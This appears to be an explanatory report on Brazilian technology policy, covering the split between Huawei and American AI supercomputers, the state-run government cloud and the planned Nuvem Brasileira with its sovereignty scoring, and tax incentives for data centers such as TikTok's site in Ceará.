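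The final agreement needs to settle who owns the models, whether RNP receives their parameters and training code, and whether Huawei can access the system remotely. The Macaíba tender already has rules on remote updates and permanent software licenses, which RNP could copy. The agreement should also establish whether the national model will start from scratch or from one of iFlytek's models. If it starts from iFlytek's, Santos's Brazilian model will be built on a Chinese one, much like the city of Rio's.

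### Buying from both sides

The government wants "not to depend on a single company, technology or country", as quoted in The Next Web's *Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American* (2026). This reasoning has some merit. One system could keep running if the other was disrupted, whether because Washington blocked spare parts for Macaíba or because Huawei withdrew its support for the Rio system. Two suppliers competing for the next contract also have reason to behave well.

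A second system only helps if the work can move to it. Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA is called CANN. A finished model is essentially a file of numbers and can usually move between the two with some effort. The code for training it efficiently is much harder to adapt, and so are the habits of the engineers who wrote it. Unless the Rio project adopts a rule like Macaíba's on moving models to other hardware, having two systems will protect only the work done at Macaíba.

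The split could do the most damage in software. The 2024 plan set aside R$292.5 million for one national software stack, but the LNCC now wants to develop a stack with the supplier of the Macaíba machine, and RNP wants one with its Chinese partners. If each stack is built around its supplier's chips, Brazil will pay twice and depend on both suppliers. A single stack that engineers test on both systems would probably be the best result of the arrangement. The LNCC and RNP would have to agree on a design before their suppliers choose one.

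The two projects will also compete for the same specialists. Santos said the Macaíba tender provides for training 5,000 Brazilians over five years. Very few are likely to specialize in training large models, and those who do will have plenty of job offers from abroad. The Next Web argues that dividing the money makes Brazil's effort less efficient but more insulated. With so few specialists, the loss of efficiency could be larger than the budget alone suggests.

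Having one Chinese and one American computer also protects Brazil less than it appears to, because the two risks are connected. The United States has restricted exports to Huawei and iFlytek since 2019 and has warned about Ascend chips, so Washington could cite the Chinese computer as a reason to create difficulties over the American one. Bjorn Beam, a consultant and former CIA officer, told Folha that business with China could cost Brazil future US investment. He said the White House was favoring members of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on the AI supply chain, and pointed to a US$7 billion financing package for Argentina. His background may bias him, but the American pressure he describes is plausible.

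The Rio project is due to start in July 2027, while Macaíba may not open until late 2028. Unless the temporary system for Macaíba fills the gap, Brazil could do almost all of its first year of large-scale training on Huawei's hardware.

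## The national cloud and data centers in Brazil

A cloud provider rents out computing over a network. A ministry requests storage, processing power or a database through the provider's software and pays for what it uses. The software that handles these requests, called the control plane, determines who gets access and which machine does what. Control of a cloud therefore depends at least as much on this software as on the data center.

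A sovereign cloud needs to keep its data in Brazil and have a Brazilian operator that can run, repair and update the software without its maker's permission. The three questions about control set out earlier cover these requirements. But a cloud also holds other people's records, so it matters which governments can demand to see them.

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can make a company under US jurisdiction hand over data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it is stored, so keeping data on a server in Brasília does not protect it by itself. If Amazon runs the service remotely or holds the encryption keys, it probably has data to hand over. It may have only encrypted data, or none, if a Brazilian state company runs everything and alone holds the keys.

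Sanctions are a separate risk, because they can cut off a service. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, which barred US companies from doing business with him until Washington lifted the sanctions that December. Similar sanctions on a ministry would immediately put its American cloud contracts at risk. Chinese suppliers also pose a risk, because a 2017 law obliges Chinese organizations to assist state intelligence work.

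### The cloud that Serpro and Dataprev run

When Santos called for a sovereign cloud in July 2024, Serpro's president, Alexandre Amorim, replied that the company already had one. According to Serpro, he also agreed with Lula that government bodies had to share their data, and offered Serpro's cloud for that purpose. That year, the Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services (MGI) signed agreements for Serpro and Dataprev to offer this "government cloud" to federal bodies, according to Serpro's *Governo Federal avança na construção da soberania digital nacional*.

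Serpro mainly handles tax records and Dataprev social security. Slides by Roncaratti (2025) set out which federal data may go where:

| Type of data | Where it may go |
|---|---|
| Classified as reserved, secret or top secret | No cloud at all |
| Confidential, such as tax, bank and personal records | Government cloud, or a commercial cloud after a risk analysis and approval by the agency's senior management |
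| Open to the public | Commercial cloud |

The exception in the middle row covers most of the records Santos wants to protect. Esther Dweck, who heads the MGI, gave a stricter account of the policy in an interview with Nassif (2026), in *Exclusivo*. She said that when she took office, she found public data scattered across commercial clouds, some of them abroad, and that a 2023 ordinance required sensitive data to move to Brazilian state companies.

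To make that possible, the government asked big technology companies to install their equipment at Dataprev. Dweck said that Huawei agreed at once, which put pressure on the others. She also said that American companies became more flexible after Donald Trump took office, partly because they feared losing foreign markets. Brazil got better terms from American suppliers because it had a Chinese one, which is some of the best evidence for Santos's preference for alternatives.

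Brazil's national cloud is housed in Brazilian buildings but runs largely on foreign technology. Serpro hosts systems from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Huawei, Google and Oracle, according to *Governo troca autossuficiência por controle de dependências na Nuvem Brasileira* (Queiroz, 2026). Serpro's *Nuvem Soberana* describes the cloud's management as 100% national. But Strickland and Borges (2026) write in *Governo avança na criação da 'nuvem brasileira'* that under such arrangements, including one that Dataprev and Oracle announced in October 2024, the data can stay in Brazil while foreign companies keep control of the management systems and contracts.

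Alexandre Improta, a Serpro manager, took a position between these two at a public hearing in September 2026. According to Queiroz, Serpro accepts that its cloud keeps data in Brazil under national operation but gives the country no control over how the platforms develop. The CLOUD Act's reach into this cloud depends on who has administrative access to each system and who holds its keys. Capital Digital's *Soberania digital* found that federal contracts do not always make clear who controls the technology or which companies can see strategic information.

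A purchase by the FNDE, the federal education fund, shows how little a Brazilian intermediary can change. The FNDE signed a contract with Serpro in 2023 and used it to obtain Foundry, a data analysis platform from the US company Palantir, through AWS's online marketplace. In July 2026 the FNDE announced that it would phase out Foundry, but on 9 October it signed a new R$65 million contract with Serpro for cloud services, software and access to marketplaces. Queiroz (2026), in *FNDE anunciou saída da Palantir, mas fechou novo contrato*, could not establish from the documents whether Palantir had stopped providing services.

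The data sharing that Lula and Santos asked for has moved slowly. Dweck told Nassif that the existing exchange system could handle only narrow queries, such as whether a taxpayer number was valid. The MGI is trying to extend it, but many databases are not ready, and the ministry has to negotiate with each body that owns a database.

### Nuvem Brasileira

The government announced Nuvem Brasileira ("Brazilian Cloud"), a project to address the gap in software, alongside the supercomputers on 20 August 2026. Its partners are the MGI, Serpro, the industrial development agency ABDI and the development bank BNDES. Santos's ministry did not sign the agreement, although the project is closer to the cloud she asked for than anything before it.

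The project has no construction budget of its own yet. The text of the agreement, published by MGI (2026), transfers no money between the partners, who pay for their share of the studies from their existing budgets. It also commits them to carrying out the resulting plan only if it proves viable and they decide to go ahead. Counting from the last signature, on 20 August, it allows this much time:

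| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Consult Brazilian suppliers | 20 October 2026 |
| Survey federal demand for cloud services | 20 November 2026 |
| Assess what Brazilian suppliers can provide | 20 January 2027 |
| Choose a model and check its legal and financial basis | 20 April 2027 |
| Draft the documents for selecting a partner | 20 July 2027 |
| Carry out the plan | 20 January 2028 |

The ABDI held the first hearing on time, on 3 September, and told the press in November that it planned to launch a public call for partners in January 2027, according to Nassif. That would be six months before the deadline for the draft documents. Either the partners are working quickly or they will open the call before deciding what they want to buy.

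The *Caderno de Apoio da Escuta de Mercado* (MGI/SERPRO/ABDI/BNDES, 2026), a preliminary paper for the hearing, outlines the proposed arrangement. A private partner would develop the software with a state company, which would run it on publicly owned equipment in Brazil. The two would share the intellectual property, and the government would have irrevocable access to the source code if the partner failed or left. Suppliers would have no permanent remote access. The encryption keys for the most critical data would stay in Brazil under the operator's exclusive control, which is the best technical defense against an order under the CLOUD Act.

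The list of services is long, running from virtual machines and databases to tools for adapting large language models. The partner would not have to write all this from nothing, because the paper points to mature open-source programs such as OpenStack and Kubernetes, which engineers anywhere can inspect and modify. Brazil would need people who understand them well enough to fix them, and the paper makes that an explicit requirement. (The organizers held the hearing on Microsoft Teams.)

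To compare bids, the partners plan to use a scale that Serpro devised. Evaluators score each cloud from 0 to 3 on 15 criteria: six for data, five for operation and four for technology. They turn each group of scores into a percentage of the maximum and combine the three:

overall score = 0.30 × data + 0.40 × operation + 0.30 × technology

A score of 61% or more counts as "high" sovereignty. Suppose a bidder offers a mostly foreign platform in a Serpro building and earns all 18 points for data (100%), 9 of 15 for operation (60%) and 3 of 12 for technology (25%). The platform's overall score would be 61.5%, so it would rate "high" with a quarter of the points for technology.

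The MGI/SERPRO/ABDI/BNDES paper partly addresses the problem. It requires evaluators to show the three percentages beside the total and recommends minimum scores on six criteria, including encryption keys and the control plane. But only one of the six belongs to the technology group, and the imaginary platform could pass them all. Andrea Fatala of Magalu Cloud, a Brazilian provider, asked at the hearing why there was no minimum for technological sovereignty. According to Queiroz, officials replied that they were still working out where to set it, because a high minimum might eliminate every supplier and a low one would achieve little.

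The disconnection test is a better idea. Engineers will cut the platform's international connection and record whether each function, from logging in to restoring a backup, keeps working fully, partly, temporarily or not at all. Improta said that Serpro had already expanded its own technical checks from about 70 to 500, and had learned that products do not always behave as documented. The test can expose a hidden dependence on a console in Virginia, but it cannot show whether Brazilian engineers could keep the platform secure for a year without foreign updates.

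The project does not extend sovereignty to hardware for now. Romes Heriberto de Araújo, a software engineering professor, told Strickland and Borges that nearly all the equipment would be foreign, so Brazil would have sovereignty only over its operation. He still saw a real gain in being able to keep working under sanctions or supply restrictions. The government has accepted roughly the same trade-off for the Macaíba supercomputer. However, the cloud's production systems must run on public property in Brazil, a stricter requirement than the supercomputer tender sets for interim capacity, which the supplier may provide remotely.

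Santos left the question of cost open when Izalci Lucas raised it in the Senate. The MGI/SERPRO/ABDI/BNDES paper makes cost a condition, since the new cloud must be competitive with the commercial ones that agencies can already buy. Araújo estimates that a cloud for the federal government needs data centers in several regions, costs billions and pays for itself only with high volume. Yet Felipe Guth, an adviser at the MGI, said at the hearing that the government would keep buying commercial services wherever they were suitable. If most agencies find them suitable, Nuvem Brasileira may never get the volume it needs to be cheap. Letting private companies use it, which the paper allows, could help. Reserving certain data for it could also help, but that would force agencies to use a service that may be worse.

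Serpro is also negotiating to expand its capacity with a data center of about 12 megawatts in a Brasília technology park, with liquid cooling for AI accelerators, according to Queiroz in *Serpro prepara rede nacional de data centers e negocia complexo*. It wants to add sites in São Paulo and Fortaleza later. Serpro redacted the expected cost of the Brasília building in its public purchasing plan, so outsiders cannot yet add it to the price of the cloud.

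The project may also move to a new ministry. In late November, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula avalia criar ministério com foco em governo digital* (2026) reported that Lula was considering creating one to centralize technology policy and oversee Serpro and Dataprev. Serpro currently answers to the finance ministry and Dataprev to the MGI. A single ministry could make both companies adopt the same cloud and push other departments to share data, which neither Santos nor Dweck has had the authority to do alone. It would also put tax and social security records under one minister, which would make independent control over access more important. If Lula creates the ministry at the start of his new term, the reorganization will coincide with the planned call for partners.

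### Data centers for Brazil and data centers in Brazil

The government cloud needs data centers, but most of the Brazilian debate about data centers concerns much larger private ones. Two policies with different aims fund these.

The AI plan includes R$2.3 billion for national data centers that run on renewable power, with priority for the North and Northeast. It aims to build capacity inside Brazil and spread it beyond São Paulo, where most of the industry is. BNDES opened a R$2 billion credit line for data centers in September 2024, with lower interest rates in those two regions. Because borrowers have to repay the loans, the credit line costs the state much less than R$2 billion.

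Redata, the special tax regime for data center services, is meant to attract investors of any nationality. The government created it by provisional measure in September 2025, but the measure expired before Congress finished considering it. The Senate passed a replacement bill on 1 September 2026, which became Law 15.504 on 16 September. According to Senado Notícias' *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026), the law suspends import duty, the federal tax on manufactured goods (IPI) and the PIS/Cofins contributions on sales and imports. Jornal de Brasília's *Senado aprova incentivos fiscais para data centers no Brasil* (2026) reports that the suspension lasts five years.

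In return, companies take on obligations and face penalties if they break them, according to Senado Notícias' *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada* (2026). The 2025 measure required them to offer at least 10% of the subsidized capacity to the Brazilian market, use only clean or renewable power, limit their water use and invest 2% of the equipment's value in Brazilian research. It cut the capacity and research requirements by a fifth in the North, Northeast and Center-West. Startupi's *Redata* (2026) notes that Congress left the executive to write the final rules.

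Startupi puts the expected loss of revenue at R$5.2 billion in 2026 and more than R$7 billion over the first years, about seven times the cost of the machine planned for Macaíba. The expected loss falls to about R$1 billion in 2027, probably because a general tax reform abolishes PIS/Cofins at the end of 2026. The actual loss in 2026 is likely to be well below the estimate because the law is in force for only the last few months of the year.

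### TikTok in Ceará

The best-known foreign project is TikTok's data center near the port of Pecém, in the northeastern state of Ceará. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than R$200 billion there over several years. Omnia, a data center company owned by the investment firm Patria, is to build the site, and Casa dos Ventos is to supply its power from new wind farms. The first phase, due in 2027, needs about 300 megawatts, and about 200 of those would power the computers.

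That is 100 times the power limit at Macaíba and 25 times the planned Serpro center in Brasília. At full load all year, it would use about 2.6 terawatt-hours, slightly under 0.5% of Brazil's electricity consumption. The developers have promised renewable power and a cooling system that recirculates its water. The Anacé, an Indigenous people who live nearby, have objected that nobody consulted them properly.

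The site is in an export processing zone, which offers exporters its own tax breaks. The project therefore does not depend on Redata, and Redata's obligation to serve the Brazilian market may not apply to it. The project passes only the first of the three questions about control, because the building is in Brazil but a foreign company will decide what its computers do and which accelerators to buy.

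The main argument against the tax relief is that Brazil would give up revenue and supply land and power, while the valuable part of the work, developing and selling AI services, took place elsewhere. Under the 2025 terms, a company could use up to 90% of a subsidized data center for customers abroad. If the tenant were American, the CLOUD Act would apply to data under its control in Ceará just as it does in Virginia. A ministry that moved its records from the United States to Ceará would gain faster connections and some protection under Brazilian law, but the records would still be subject to US orders.

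The government presents Redata as a way to win investment that would otherwise go to other countries. Fernando Haddad, then finance minister, said in 2025 that the policy could attract R$2 trillion over ten years, and the government argued that about 60% of Brazil's digital processing took place abroad. If a company would not have come without the tax break, the government loses no revenue by exempting its equipment, so the estimated cost of Redata is too high. The money is largely wasted on any company that would have come anyway for the wind power. The government has also promised jobs, but this is a weaker argument because most of them are in construction and a finished data center employs few people for its cost.

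The reserved capacity could matter much more. At a 300-megawatt site, the reduced 8% requirement for the Northeast would reserve 24 megawatts, eight times Macaíba's limit. But the 2025 measure only required companies to offer this capacity to the domestic market. It did not set a low price or give public laboratories priority, and a company might meet the requirement by serving its own Brazilian users. To secure computing power for Brazilian research through Redata, the government would have to include specific terms on price, type of equipment and access in the executive's rules.
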